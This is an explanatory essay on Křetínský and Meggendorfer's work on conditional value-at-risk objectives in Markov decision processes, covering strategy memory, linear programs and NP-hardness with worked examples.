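# Jan Křetínský on conditional value-at-risk objectives in Markov decision processes

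## Why expected value misses rare bad outcomes, and what conditional value-at-risk measures

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a risk measure that became established in finance. It is the average result over the worst fraction p of cases, such as the worst 5%, whereas the expected value is the average over all cases. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (LICS 2018), Jan Křetínský and Tobias Meggendorfer, both then at the Technical University of Munich, applied CVaR to systems in which a controller's decisions and chance together determine what happens next. They worked out which control strategies can meet a CVaR requirement and how much computation it takes to find one.

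### The model and a two-action example

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states, one of which is the start. In each state the controller picks an available action, and each action has fixed, known probabilities for the next state. A run is an infinite sequence of alternating states and actions. A strategy is the controller's rule for picking actions. In general, it has a memory, a rule for updating the memory after each step, and a rule for choosing the next action from the current state and memory. Both rules can be randomized, and so can the initial content of the memory. Once the strategy is fixed, the probabilities of the runs are determined.

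A payoff assigns a number to each run, and higher is better. Křetínský and Meggendorfer treat two payoffs that are basic in verification, the field that proves properties of such models. In weighted reachability, each target state has a value, and the payoff is the value of the first target the run reaches, or 0 if it reaches none. This suits tasks that end. Mean payoff is the average reward per step over an infinite run, which suits systems that never stop, such as servers. The running average may never settle, so the formal definition takes its lower limit. Others had already optimised CVaR for discounted, total or immediate rewards, but to Křetínský and Meggendorfer's knowledge nobody had done so for these two payoffs.

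One of their examples has a single decision. From the start state, action a always leads to a state worth 5. Action b leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. If the run then stays in the state it reaches forever and collects that state's value as its reward at every step, the mean payoff is also that value, so the example works for both payoffs. The expected value is 5 for a and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for b, so a controller that maximises expected value takes b.

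### What the usual summaries leave out

An objective of this kind uses a payoff to assign each run a number, then reduces the distribution of payoffs to one number for the strategy. If that number is the expectation, b scores 9, the same as an action that always yields 9, so the score does not reveal that one run in ten ends with nothing. This hardly matters over thousands of independent runs whose payoffs add up, since b will almost surely come out far ahead of a. It matters when there is only one run, or when a bad run does harm that later good runs cannot repair. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average.

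Variance can supplement the expectation by measuring how widely payoffs spread around their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0 for a and 3 for b. But variance counts deviations above and below the mean alike. An action that pays 8 with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1 has the same expectation as b, 9, and the same standard deviation, 3, yet it never pays less than 8. Combining mean and variance into one score can even favour a plainly worse option, as Majumdar and Pavone show with costs, where lower is better. Suppose that a controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/4, and that a rival has the same costs except that the 1 becomes a 2. The rival never costs less, but its costs spread less, so its mean plus variance is 3.4375, against 3.75 for the original. A robot that minimises this sum therefore picks the rival.

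Verification has traditionally used the worst case, meaning the payoff of the worst possible run. This is usually too pessimistic when chance is involved, because the worst run may have probability 0, like a fair coin landing tails forever. Even when the bad outcome has positive probability, the worst case does not depend on how small that probability is. Action b would still score 0 if its chance of a zero payoff were one in a billion. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of an autonomous car that would never leave the garage if its goal were never to crash.

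Value-at-risk (VaR) is the payoff at the boundary of the worst fraction p of cases. Křetínský and Meggendorfer define it as the supremum of all numbers r for which the probability of a payoff of at most r does not exceed p. At p = 0.05 the VaR is 5 for a and 0 for b, which seems to reflect the risk in b fairly. At p = 0.2 the VaR of b is 10, because the zeros make up only half of the worst fifth of cases and the boundary falls among the tens. It would still be 10 if the bad outcome were worth minus a million. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example, again in costs. One option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At p = 0.3 the VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so minimising VaR selects the second despite its 0.2 probability of costing ten billion.

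In finance VaR has a further defect, which is that it can penalize diversification. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, consider two bonds that never default together. Suppose each loses 100 with probability 4%. At p = 0.05 either bond alone has a VaR of zero, but someone who holds both loses 100 with probability 8%, so the VaR rises to 100. CVaR is 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. It is less clear how much this matters for a controller. Majumdar and Pavone want risk measures for robots to reward diversification, but concede that diversification has no obvious meaning for low-level control, where a robot cannot perform the parts of its task separately. In an MDP, VaR's insensitivity to the severity of bad outcomes is the more serious defect.

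CVaR uses the same fraction p but averages all the outcomes within it. The table compares the measures for a, b and the mirror image of b.

| Action | Expectation | Standard deviation | Worst case | VaR, p = 0.05 | CVaR, p = 0.05 | VaR, p = 0.2 | CVaR, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: 5 for certain | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| b: 10 (0.9) or 0 (0.1) | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
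| b mirrored: 8 (0.9) or 18 (0.1) | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### The exact definition

At p = 0.05 the CVaR of b is 0, because the payoff is zero throughout the worst twentieth of cases. At p = 0.2 it is 5, because the worst fifth consists of the 0.1 probability of zero and another 0.1 from the 0.9 probability of ten. For a payoff with a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average payoff on condition that it is no higher than the VaR. In weighted reachability this formula can give the wrong value, because the payoff takes only finitely many values and the VaR itself has positive probability. For b at p = 0.2 the VaR is 10, and since no payoff of b exceeds 10, the conditional average is the plain expectation, 9.

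The definition therefore splits the lump. Write X for the payoff, v for its VaR at p, q for the probability that the payoff is below v, and m for the average payoff in those cases (0 if there are none). Then

CVaR_p(X) = (q · m + (p − q) · v) / p.

The first product covers the cases strictly below v. The second adds as much of the probability at v as is needed to bring the total to p. For b at p = 0.2 this gives (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10)/0.2 = 5. At p = 1 the CVaR is the expectation, and for p = 0 Křetínský and Meggendorfer define it as the worst case, ignoring events of probability 0. For p between 0 and 1, the CVaR of b is 0 up to p = 0.1 and 10 − 1/p from there on, so it rises above the 5 of action a once p exceeds 0.2. A designer who cares about the worst tenth of cases should therefore take a, and one who cares about the worst half should take b, whose CVaR is then 8. Acerbi and Tasche prove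 that CVaR always changes continuously with p, whereas the VaR of b jumps from 0 to 10 as p reaches 0.1.

So despite its name, CVaR is not always a conditional average. No event defined by the payoff alone contains exactly the worst fifth of b's cases, which is why Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" and prefer "expected shortfall". Křetínský and Meggendorfer describe a way to construct such an event. Each run is given a random number between 0 and 1 that has no influence on anything. The worst fifth can then be all the runs that pay 0, plus the runs that pay 10 and have a number below 1/9. A simulation would show about the same split. In a thousand runs of b, about half of the lowest two hundred payoffs will be 0 and the other half 10. More generally, Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average over the worst share p of a random sample approaches CVaR as the sample grows.

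A second formula gives the same number without mentioning the VaR:

CVaR_p(X) = the maximum over all t of t − (1/p) · E(max(t − X, 0)).

Here t is a threshold, and max(t − X, 0) is the amount by which the payoff falls short of it. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the two formulas agree. To see why, suppose t rises by a small amount. The first term grows by that amount, and the penalty grows by that amount times P(X < t)/p. Raising t therefore increases the value as long as P(X < t) < p, which holds until t reaches the VaR. For b at p = 0.2 and t between 0 and 10, the average shortfall is 0.1t and the formula gives t − 0.5t = 0.5t, which reaches 5 at t = 10. Above 10, the payoffs of 10 also fall short of the threshold, and the value drops. At p = 0.05 the same calculation gives t − 2t = −t, so the best threshold is 0 and the CVaR is 0.

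### Could the rewards express severity instead?

A defender of expected value can answer that the problem is the values assigned to outcomes, not the averaging. If ending with nothing is a disaster, it should not have the value 0. With a value of −50, the expectation of b falls to 4, below the 5 of a, and any value under −40 is enough to make b worse than a. This works quite generally for weighted reachability, because the payoff is a single number that depends only on the target. A designer can therefore replace every value x with u(x), where u is a concave function that gives losses more weight than equal gains. Expected utility theory models risk aversion this way.

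This approach is harder when rewards build up along the run, because the harm from another loss may depend on what the run has already lost. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for discounted sums, in which later rewards count for less, a reward attached to single states and actions cannot in general rank all strategies as a concave utility of the total would. A suitable reward does always exist if it only has to make one chosen strategy come out best, at least when that strategy uses no memory or randomness. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to weighted reachability. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until the behaviour looks safe can turn into "cost function hacking", and that careless adjustments can make a robot behave irrationally.

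For a fixed t, the expression inside the maximum in the threshold formula is an ordinary expected utility. Its utility function rises with slope 1/p up to t and is flat above t, so only shortfalls below t affect it. CVaR is the value of this expression at the best t, which is the VaR of the strategy being evaluated. CVaR is therefore an expected utility whose kink depends on the strategy's own payoff distribution. At p = 0.2, the kink is at 5 for action a and at 10 for action b. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) places CVaR in a family called optimized certainty equivalents, in which the decision maker chooses a sure amount to consume today and applies a utility function to what is left of an uncertain income. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) also lists CVaR among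 the members of this family. For CVaR, the utility function gives no value to a surplus and subtracts 1/p for each unit of deficit.

The objection is still partly right. If the only goal is the highest possible CVaR, the controller can maximise over strategies and t in either order. So there is always some fixed t for which a strategy with the best expected utility also has the best CVaR, and a designer who knew that t could write it into the target values. But finding t is part of the problem, and no single utility function reproduces the CVaR of every strategy, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and CVaR is not. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) derives from the same formula that CVaR is convex in the probabilities, so a coin toss between two strategies of equal CVaR can be worse than either.

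A committed expected-utility theorist will count this dependence against CVaR, with some reason. Suppose p is 0.125 and a fair coin is tossed before the choice between a and b. The run either ends at once with a payoff of 20 or goes on to the choice, depending on the toss. Before the toss, planning to take b has a CVaR of 6 and planning to take a has a CVaR of 5, so b is better. If the run goes on to the choice, b then has a CVaR of 2 and a still has 5, so a is better. The preference changes because of a branch that can no longer happen. Majumdar and Pavone regard such dependence as irrational. They recommend applying a risk measure step by step, working backwards from the end of the process, though they admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret. CVaR over complete runs is easier to interpret but allows this inconsistency.

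The choice between expected value and CVaR seems to depend on what the designer knows. A designer who can assign a defensible numerical value to every outcome does not need CVaR. But a fixed table of rewards cannot express a requirement such as "the worst 5% of runs must average at least 2", because the requirement refers to a share of the strategy's own runs.

### Group-by objectives

Křetínský submitted *Modern Probabilistic Verification* at Masaryk University in Brno in 2018 as his habilitation thesis, the qualification for a professorship in the Czech system. In chapter 4, he motivates risk-averse control with the question "How bad are the bad cases?" and compares analysing a system to querying a database whose records are the system's runs. Taking the average of the runs corresponds to the expectation, and taking their minimum corresponds to the worst-case view. Counting the runs whose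 payoff is above a threshold gives the probability that the payoff is high enough. Grouping the runs by value and counting each group comes close to the analysis of quantiles and CVaR, because it keeps the shape of the distribution. He calls such objectives "group-by" objectives, after the database command. A query can also group runs by the state they occupy at a given moment, as a biologist might want for a large population of cells.

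In 2018, Křetínský applied to the German Research Foundation (DFG) for funding to pursue this. The DFG project, *Group-by Objectives in Probabilistic Verification*, ran from 2020 to 2025. Its abstract uses the database analogy and proposes to generalise quantile analysis, but does not mention CVaR by name. Křetínský was the applicant until December 2023, when Javier Esparza took over.

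## One objective: which strategies are needed and how to compute them

A controller can mix two strategies by tossing a coin once at the start and following the selected strategy throughout. The expectation of the mixture is the weighted average of the two expectations, so mixing never helps when the only goal is a high expectation. The CVaR of a mixture need not be the weighted average of the two CVaRs, and several of Křetínský and Meggendorfer's results for a single payoff depend on how CVaR behaves under mixing.

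### Mixing strategies and averaging payoffs

At p = 0.2, actions a and b of the two-action example both have a CVaR of 5. If the controller chooses between them with a fair coin, the reward is 0 with probability 0.05, 5 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.45. The worst fifth of outcomes then consists of all the zeros, plus fives with total probability 0.15, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 5)/0.2 = 3.75. It is lower because fives from a replace the tens that b alone would contribute. Křetínský and Meggendorfer calculate that every strategy that randomises between the two actions has a CVaR below 5. The lowest value is about 2.78, when the controller takes a with probability 1/9.

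The threshold formula shows why mixing cannot help. Write g(t) for the expression that it maximises, t − (1/p) · E(max(t − X, 0)). Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, write this formula as a function of the payoff's probability distribution alone, and in that form it is easy to see that g(t) is linear in the distribution as long as t stays fixed. If the controller follows strategy 1 with probability λ and strategy 2 otherwise, then for every t

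g_mix(t) = λ · g₁(t) + (1 − λ) · g₂(t) ≤ λ · CVaR_p(1) + (1 − λ) · CVaR_p(2).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so it also bounds the maximum of g_mix, which is the CVaR of the mixture. The mixture's CVaR is therefore never higher than the weighted average of the two CVaRs, and it equals that average only if one threshold is best for both strategies. In the example, the best threshold is 5 for a and 10 for b. For the fair mixture, g_mix is largest at t = 5, where g is 5 for a and 2.5 for b, so the mixture's CVaR is 3.75.

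In finance, people usually combine risks by averaging the payoffs, which reverses the inequality. An investor who puts half of the money into X and half into Y receives (X + Y)/2 in every case. Let t₁ and t₂ be the best thresholds for X and Y. The shortfall of (X + Y)/2 below (t₁ + t₂)/2 is at most the average of the shortfalls of X below t₁ and Y below t₂, because a surplus in one can offset a deficit in the other. So the CVaR of the combined payoff is at least the average of the two CVaRs. Half of a plus half of b pays 2.5 with probability 0.1 and 7.5 with probability 0.9, which gives a CVaR of 5 at p = 0.2, compared with 3.75 for the coin toss. The gain can be large when the risks are independent. At p = 0.05, a single b has a CVaR of 0, but half shares in two independent copies of b pay nothing with probability only 0.01, and their CVaR is 4. Tossing a coin to pick one of the two copies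 leaves the CVaR at 0.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer's lemma on the mixing inequality is easy to misread because it uses the notation λX₁ + (1 − λ)X₂, which normally denotes an average of payoffs. The inequality would be false under that reading. Their proof combines the distribution functions, so it establishes the inequality for mixtures. This is the case that matters for weighted reachability, where each run ends in one target and the controller cannot average the payoffs of two targets within a run.

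VaR does not in general behave linearly under mixing, although their introduction groups it with the expectation as a quantity that does. At p = 0.05 the VaR is 5 for a and 0 for b. If the controller takes a with probability 3/4, the VaR of the mixture is 5, whereas linearity would give 3.75. The probability of reaching a fixed threshold does behave linearly. A payoff of at least 5 has probability 1 under a, 0.9 under b and 0.975 under the mixture. The VaR at fraction q is at least v exactly when payoffs below v have a total probability of at most q, so a mixture can meet this requirement only if at least one of its parts does.

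### A single requirement needs neither memory nor coins

Křetínský and Meggendorfer study requirements that set lower bounds on the expectation, the VaR or the CVaR of a payoff, alone or in combination. They prove, for both weighted reachability and mean payoff, that if there is only one such bound and some strategy meets it, then a strategy without memory or randomization also meets it.

In weighted reachability, only the probabilities of reaching the targets matter. A memoryless randomised strategy gives the same probabilities as a mixture of finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies. By the mixing inequality, at least one strategy in the mixture has a CVaR no lower than that of the whole mixture, so randomisation is unnecessary. The threshold formula leads to the same conclusion, because at the best t, maximising CVaR reduces to maximising an ordinary expectation, which requires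 neither memory nor randomisation.

The result depends on the payoff. Meggendorfer (2022) shows in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* that minimising the CVaR of the total cost a run accumulates before reaching a goal can take exponential memory, even with no other requirement. In his example, runs arrive in batches at a state where the controller chooses between a safe action and a riskier one with a slightly lower expected cost. The choice makes no difference for batches that will finish with a total cost below the VaR. For batches entirely in the tail above the VaR, only the expected remaining cost matters, so the riskier action is better. The safe action is better for the one batch that straddles the VaR, and the controller may have to count exponentially many steps to recognise it. Weighted reachability has no running total, so a run's past does not affect the value of a given target.

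Meggendorfer found no case in which randomisation helps with this problem and conjectured that none exists. The threshold formula supports this conjecture, because once t is fixed, the task is to minimise the expected cost above t, and a controller that tracks the cost so far can do that without randomising.

### Two requirements need coins

Suppose now that the expectation must be at least 6 and the CVaR at p = 0.05 at least 2. Action a fails the first requirement because its expectation is 5, and action b fails the second because its CVaR is 0. A controller that cannot randomise must choose one of them, and memory does not help because there is nothing to remember at the first step. If the controller instead takes a with probability 3/4 and b otherwise, the expectation is (3/4) × 5 + (1/4) × 9 = 6. Zeros then have probability 0.025, which is half of the worst 5% of outcomes, and fives fill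 the other half. The CVaR is therefore 2.5, which is lower than action a's 5 but still meets the requirement.

For weighted reachability, memoryless randomized strategies are enough under what Křetínský and Meggendorfer call the attraction assumption, which requires that either every strategy reaches a target with probability 1 or no target has a negative value. Their proof uses an earlier theorem that, for any strategy, some memoryless randomized strategy reaches each target with at least the same probability. If every strategy reaches a target with probability 1, these probabilities must be equal. Otherwise, any extra probability comes from runs that would have reached no target and received 0, and reaching a target with a value of 0 or more cannot lower what they receive.

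One payoff stochastically dominates another if, for every number r, it is no more likely than the other to be at most r. The dominating payoff therefore tends to be larger, although a remark in the paper has this reversed. Replacing a payoff with one that dominates it never lowers the expectation, VaR or CVaR, so a strategy with a dominating payoff meets every lower bound on these quantities that the original strategy met.

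If targets can have negative values, it may be worth avoiding them all, and the controller may then need memory. Suppose action a stays in the start state, which is not a target, while b leads to a target worth 5 with probability 0.9 and to one worth −5 with probability 0.1. Let the required expectation be 1 and the required CVaR −3 at p = 0.05. To meet both requirements, the controller has to keep about three quarters of the runs in the start state forever. Without memory, it would choose b with the same probability at every step, and if that probability were positive, almost every run would eventually leave the start state.

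### The linear program

To find a suitable strategy, Křetínský and Meggendorfer adapt a linear program from *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015). The goal in that paper is to maximise expected mean payoff subject to a VaR requirement, such as "with probability 95% the long-run average is not negative". The new program must also identify the worst fraction p of the runs.

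It starts from a guess t for the VaR. States from which the run can no longer reach any target count as targets worth 0. Let r(s) be the value of target s, c the required CVaR and e the required expectation. The variables, none of them negative, are:

- y_a, the expected number of times that the controller uses action a
- x_s, the probability that the run ends in target s
- z_s, the part of x_s that belongs to the worst fraction p.

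The constraints form four groups.

**Flow balance.** For every state s,

[1 if s is the start, otherwise 0] + Σ_a y_a · P(s | a) = Σ_(a available in s) y_a + x_s.

The left side is the expected number of arrivals in s. The right side is the expected number of times the process then takes another action or, if s is a target, ends. Currents into and out of a junction in an electrical circuit balance in the same way.

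**Reaching targets.** Σ_s x_s = 1, so every run ends in some target with probability 1.

The constraints on z_s cut out the worst fraction p of outcomes. For targets worth less than t, z_s = x_s. For targets worth exactly t, z_s ≤ x_s. The z_s of all these targets add up to p. This is the split from the exact definition of CVaR, with the guess t in place of the VaR.

The constraint Σ z_s · r(s) ≥ p · c, summed over the targets worth at most t, ensures that the CVaR is at least c, because dividing the sum by p gives the CVaR. The constraint Σ x_s · r(s) ≥ e, summed over all targets, ensures that the expectation is at least e, because this sum is the expectation.

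The designer can obtain a memoryless strategy from any solution by choosing each action a available in a state with probability proportional to y_a.

The guess is necessary because the VaR depends on the strategy, which the program has to find. Without a fixed t, it would not be clear which targets belong to the worst fraction, and the constraints would no longer be linear. The VaR of a weighted-reachability payoff is always one of the values the payoff can take, and there are no more of these than states, so the designer can solve one linear program for each value. Each program takes polynomial time, so the whole procedure does too. A strategy is not a solution for a given t if the targets below t have a total probability above p, which means t is too high, or if the targets up to t have a total probability below p, which means t is too low. In one borderline case, the targets up to t have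 a total probability of exactly p and the true VaR is the next higher value, but the formula still gives the right CVaR.

In the example, let w be the probability of action a. Flow balance gives x₅ = w, x₁₀ = 0.9(1 − w) and x₀ = 0.1(1 − w). The expectation is 9 − 4w, which is at least 6 when w ≤ 0.75. There are three guesses to try.

- **t = 0:** the worst twentieth consists only of zeros, so the CVaR is 0 and the requirement fails.
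- **t = 10:** all the zeros and fives would have to fit into the worst twentieth with room to spare, but their total probability is 0.1 + 0.9w, which is always more than 0.05.
- **t = 5:** z₀ = 0.1(1 − w) and z₅ = 0.05 − 0.1(1 − w). The CVaR constraint is 5 · z₅ ≥ 0.05 × 2, so z₅ must be at least 0.02, and this holds when w ≥ 0.70.

The controller must therefore choose action a with probability between 0.70 and 0.75. As that probability rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the expectation falls from 6.2 to exactly 6 and the CVaR rises from exactly 2 to 2.5. A designer who prefers one end of the range can have the program maximise the expectation or the CVaR instead of only bounding it.

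If the requirement were a VaR of at least 5 instead of a bound on the CVaR, any w from 0.50 to 0.75 would satisfy it. At w = 0.50 the VaR is still 5, but every run in the worst twentieth ends with nothing. The VaR requirement also needs no guess, because it only bounds the total probability of the targets worth less than 5.

The threshold formula gives the same result. For any t, the CVaR is at least c if Σ x_s · max(t − r(s), 0) ≤ p · (t − c). At t = 5 this is 0.5(1 − w) ≤ 0.15, so w ≥ 0.70.

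Křetínský and Meggendorfer conclude that with one payoff, CVaR constraints provide risk-averse strategies "at no additional cost". This holds for the complexity class, since maximising the expectation alone also takes polynomial time. In practice, however, one may have to solve as many linear programs as there are target values, and Křetínský notes in his habilitation thesis that linear programming is precise but slow for MDPs. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of components in the system.

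### Mean payoff and the memory it needs

The problem for mean payoff, the long-run average reward, reduces to reachability. With probability 1, a run eventually stays inside one maximal end component, a largest set of states in which the controller can remain and move between any two states. Within a component, the controller can secure the best possible long-run average with probability 1 from any entry state, without memory or randomization. Any strategy that stays in the component exceeds that average with probability 0.

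The designer can therefore compute each component's best average and collapse the component into a single state. From that state, the controller can take any action that led out of the component, or a new action, "remain", which leads to a target worth the component's best average. The result is a weighted-reachability problem in which every strategy reaches a target with probability 1, so the linear program applies. Finding the components and their best averages takes polynomial time, so mean payoff with bounds on expectation, VaR and CVaR can also be solved in polynomial time.

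Translating the solution back to the real model requires some memory. Suppose that action a keeps the run in the start state, where it earns 5 per step, and that b leads permanently to a state worth 10 per step with probability 0.9 or to one worth 0 with probability 0.1. The collapsed model is the original two-action example, with "remain" in place of a, and the answer is again a probability between 0.70 and 0.75. But in the real model, a controller without memory would randomize again at every step and, if b had any positive probability, would almost surely leave eventually. The controller therefore needs memory to record a decision to stay.

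Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that two memory states are always enough if the memory can change at random. In the state "search", the controller moves between components with random actions. At a random moment it switches to "remain" and from then on plays the best strategy for the component it is in. With suitable probabilities, it stays in each component as often as any given strategy would and earns at least as much there, so its payoff dominates that of the given strategy. Chatterjee and colleagues had already found that a different objective, an expectation requirement combined with a probability guarantee, also needs memory, as well as randomization.

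Where a strategy randomises can affect how much memory it needs. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, classify finite-memory strategies by whether the initial memory, the actions or the memory updates are random. Kuhn's classical theorem shows that a single random choice among complete plans is equivalent to random choices at every step, but it assumes unlimited memory. Main and Randour show that with finite memory, random actions can produce behaviour that a random initial memory state cannot. They count two strategies as equivalent only if all runs have the same probabilities. Equal payoffs are easier to achieve, and in the example above the controller could make its one toss in any of the three places.

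A controller without coins may need a very large memory. Křetínský and Meggendorfer change action b so that it leaves the start state only with probability ε, after which the odds of 0.9 and 0.1 apply as before. To meet the requirements, between 25% and 30% of the runs must still leave. A controller without coins can achieve this by playing b k times and then a forever, since a fraction 1 − (1 − ε)^k of the runs leaves during those k plays. For ε = 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, k must lie between 295 and 365. The controller needs a separate memory state for each play of b, because returning to an earlier one would make it repeat b forever, and one more state for a, so it needs at least 296. For ε = 2⁻²⁰ the minimum is about 302,000, although ε takes only ten more bits to write down.

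With random memory updates, two memory states are enough for any ε. The controller starts by playing b and, after each step in which the run has not left, switches permanently to a with probability 3ε. Slightly more than a quarter of the runs leave before the switch. The linear program for the collapsed model gives nearly the same rule. For ε = 2⁻¹⁰, its solutions play b between 256 and about 307 times on average, and when the average is 256, the probability of choosing "remain" at each visit is almost exactly 3/1024, or 3ε.

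Křetínský and Meggendorfer add that the exponential bound holds for every strategy whose memory changes deterministically, even if its actions are random. This example does not show that under their own definitions, which let the memory update depend on the action just played. A controller can choose a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4 at the first step, record which one it played, and repeat it from then on. That takes three memory states, whatever ε is. In general, though, giving up random updates can increase the memory needed. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for their combination of requirements, strategies with deterministic updates need an amount of memory that depends on the MDP, even with a single reward.

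## Several objectives at once: why the problem becomes hard

Many controllers must meet requirements on several payoffs, called dimensions, with a single strategy. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a free and a premium download service. Free connections must average 1 Mbps and premium connections 10 Mbps, and 95% of premium connections must reach at least 5 Mbps. When demand is high, the company can rent extra servers, whose cost is a third payoff. The company might add a CVaR requirement that the slowest 5% of premium connections average at least 4 Mbps. Each requirement concerns one payoff, and the worst 5% of runs for one payoff may be quite different from the worst 5% for another.

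Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that CVaR requirements on several payoffs make the problem NP-hard. Having several payoffs is not enough on its own to make it hard. If the controller has no choices, one can compute the distribution of each payoff and check every requirement separately. The problem also takes polynomial time, however many payoffs there are, if the requirements are only on expectations, or on expectations and minimum values that almost every run must reach.

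### What the complexity classes mean

An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and the known methods can take exponential time on the worst inputs.

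PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. The algorithm may take exponential time, since it can reuse the same memory to try one case after another. PSPACE includes all of NP. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and the running time may then be doubly exponential. Membership in PSPACE or EXPSPACE is only an upper bound, so a faster algorithm may still exist.

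### The reduction from 3-SAT

3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal in every clause true. Křetínský and Meggendorfer translate each 3-SAT formula into an MDP with CVaR requirements that some strategy can meet if and only if such an assignment exists.

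Let the formula have M variables and N clauses. The MDP has one payoff for each variable and one for each clause. A run first moves to a question state for one of the variables, each with probability 1/M, where the controller answers "true" or "false". Half of the runs then end in a payout that counts only towards that variable's payoff. After "true" the payout is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and after "false" it is always 5, as with actions b and a of the two-action example. The other half move to a state for the literal that the answer makes true, and from there to a clause containing that literal, chosen uniformly at random. Reaching a clause adds 1 to that clause's payoff.

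Among the payout runs for a variable, either definite answer gives a CVaR of 5 at p = 0.2, and choosing randomly between them always gives less. A CVaR requirement can therefore force a definite answer. But the requirement has to apply to the variable's payoff over all runs, and this payoff is 0 in most of them because they end elsewhere in the model.

The constants printed in the paper, p = (M − 1)/M + 0.1/M = 1 − 0.9/M and a required CVaR of 5, do not account for all of these zeros. Payout runs for a given variable have a total probability of 0.5/M, so at least a fraction 1 − 0.5/M of runs yield 0 in its dimension. This fraction exceeds p, so the CVaR is 0 under every strategy and none can meet the requirement, even if the formula has a solution. The reprint in Křetínský's habilitation thesis has the same constants.

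The proof works with the following correction, which is not in the paper:

p = 1 − 0.4/M, with a required CVaR of 0.5/(M − 0.4).

The tail now contains all the zeros from elsewhere, with probability 1 − 0.5/M, plus the worst fifth of the payout runs, with probability 0.1/M. If the answer is definite, that fifth averages 5 and contributes 0.5/M, which gives exactly the required CVaR when divided by p. If the controller tosses a coin, the fifth averages less than 5 and the CVaR is too low. With three variables, p is about 0.867 and the required CVaR is about 0.192. Either definite answer reaches that value, but a fair coin gives only 0.144.

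The clause requirements ensure that the assignment satisfies every clause. If an assignment makes some literal of a clause true, the run reaches that literal's state with probability 0.5/M and continues from there to the clause with probability at least 1/N, so the clause's expected payoff is at least 0.5/(MN). If all three literals are false, the expected payoff is 0. Křetínský and Meggendorfer therefore require an expectation of at least 0.5/(MN) for each clause, which they write as a CVaR at p = 1. Their problem definition excludes p = 1, but p = 1 − 0.25/(MN) with a required CVaR of 0.25/(MN − 0.25) also separates the two cases.

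Without the requirements on the variables, a controller could meet every clause requirement whether or not the formula had a solution. If it made every choice by flipping a fair coin, it would reach each literal with probability 0.25/M and each clause, through its three literals, with probability at least 0.75/(MN), which is enough to meet the clause requirements.

The MDP has only 6M + N + 1 states, so a polynomial-time algorithm for CVaR requirements would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The same proof covers mean payoff, because each run ends in a state where it can stay forever and collect the same reward at every step. The proof requires the number of payoffs to grow with the formula.

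### Reachability: one guess for each payoff

For weighted reachability, the problem with several payoffs is NP-complete. With one payoff, it is enough to solve a linear program for each possible value of the VaR. With several, the program still has a single set of variables for the strategy and the probabilities of the targets, but it cuts out a separate worst fraction for each payoff, so the VaRs of all the payoffs must be guessed together. A correct list of guesses is short, and a linear program can check it in polynomial time, so this NP-hard problem is also in NP.

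In the 3-SAT model, a variable's payoff has a VaR of 10 if the variable is true and 5 if it is false. Guessing the VaRs therefore amounts to guessing one of the 2^M possible assignments to the M variables.

If the number of payoffs is fixed, the designer can try all combinations in polynomial time, but this is practical only for a few payoffs. With 50 target values, two payoffs require up to 2,500 linear programs and ten payoffs about 10^17. VaR requirements do not add to this growth because they need no guess.

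The strategies still need little memory. Two memory states with random updates are enough for any number of payoffs, and if no target has a negative value in any dimension, the controller needs no memory. The short list of possible VaRs is specific to reachability. For weights that accumulate along a run, *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that deciding even a single CVaR threshold is at least as hard as the Positivity problem for linear recurrences.

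### Mean payoff: averaging inside a component

The designer can compute the best value of each maximal end component in advance when there is a single mean payoff, but there may be no best value when there are several. Suppose a component has two states, left and right. Staying in the left state earns (1, 0) per step, staying in the right state earns (0, 1), and moving between them earns (0, 0). The controller can favour either payoff or divide its time between the states, and the best division may depend on what happens in other components.

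Suppose half of the runs stay on the left forever and half on the right. Each payoff is then 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, so at p = 0.6 its CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 1)/0.6 = 1/6. If every run instead spends half its time on each side, it has a payoff of 1/2 in both dimensions, so both CVaRs rise to 1/2 while the expectations stay the same.

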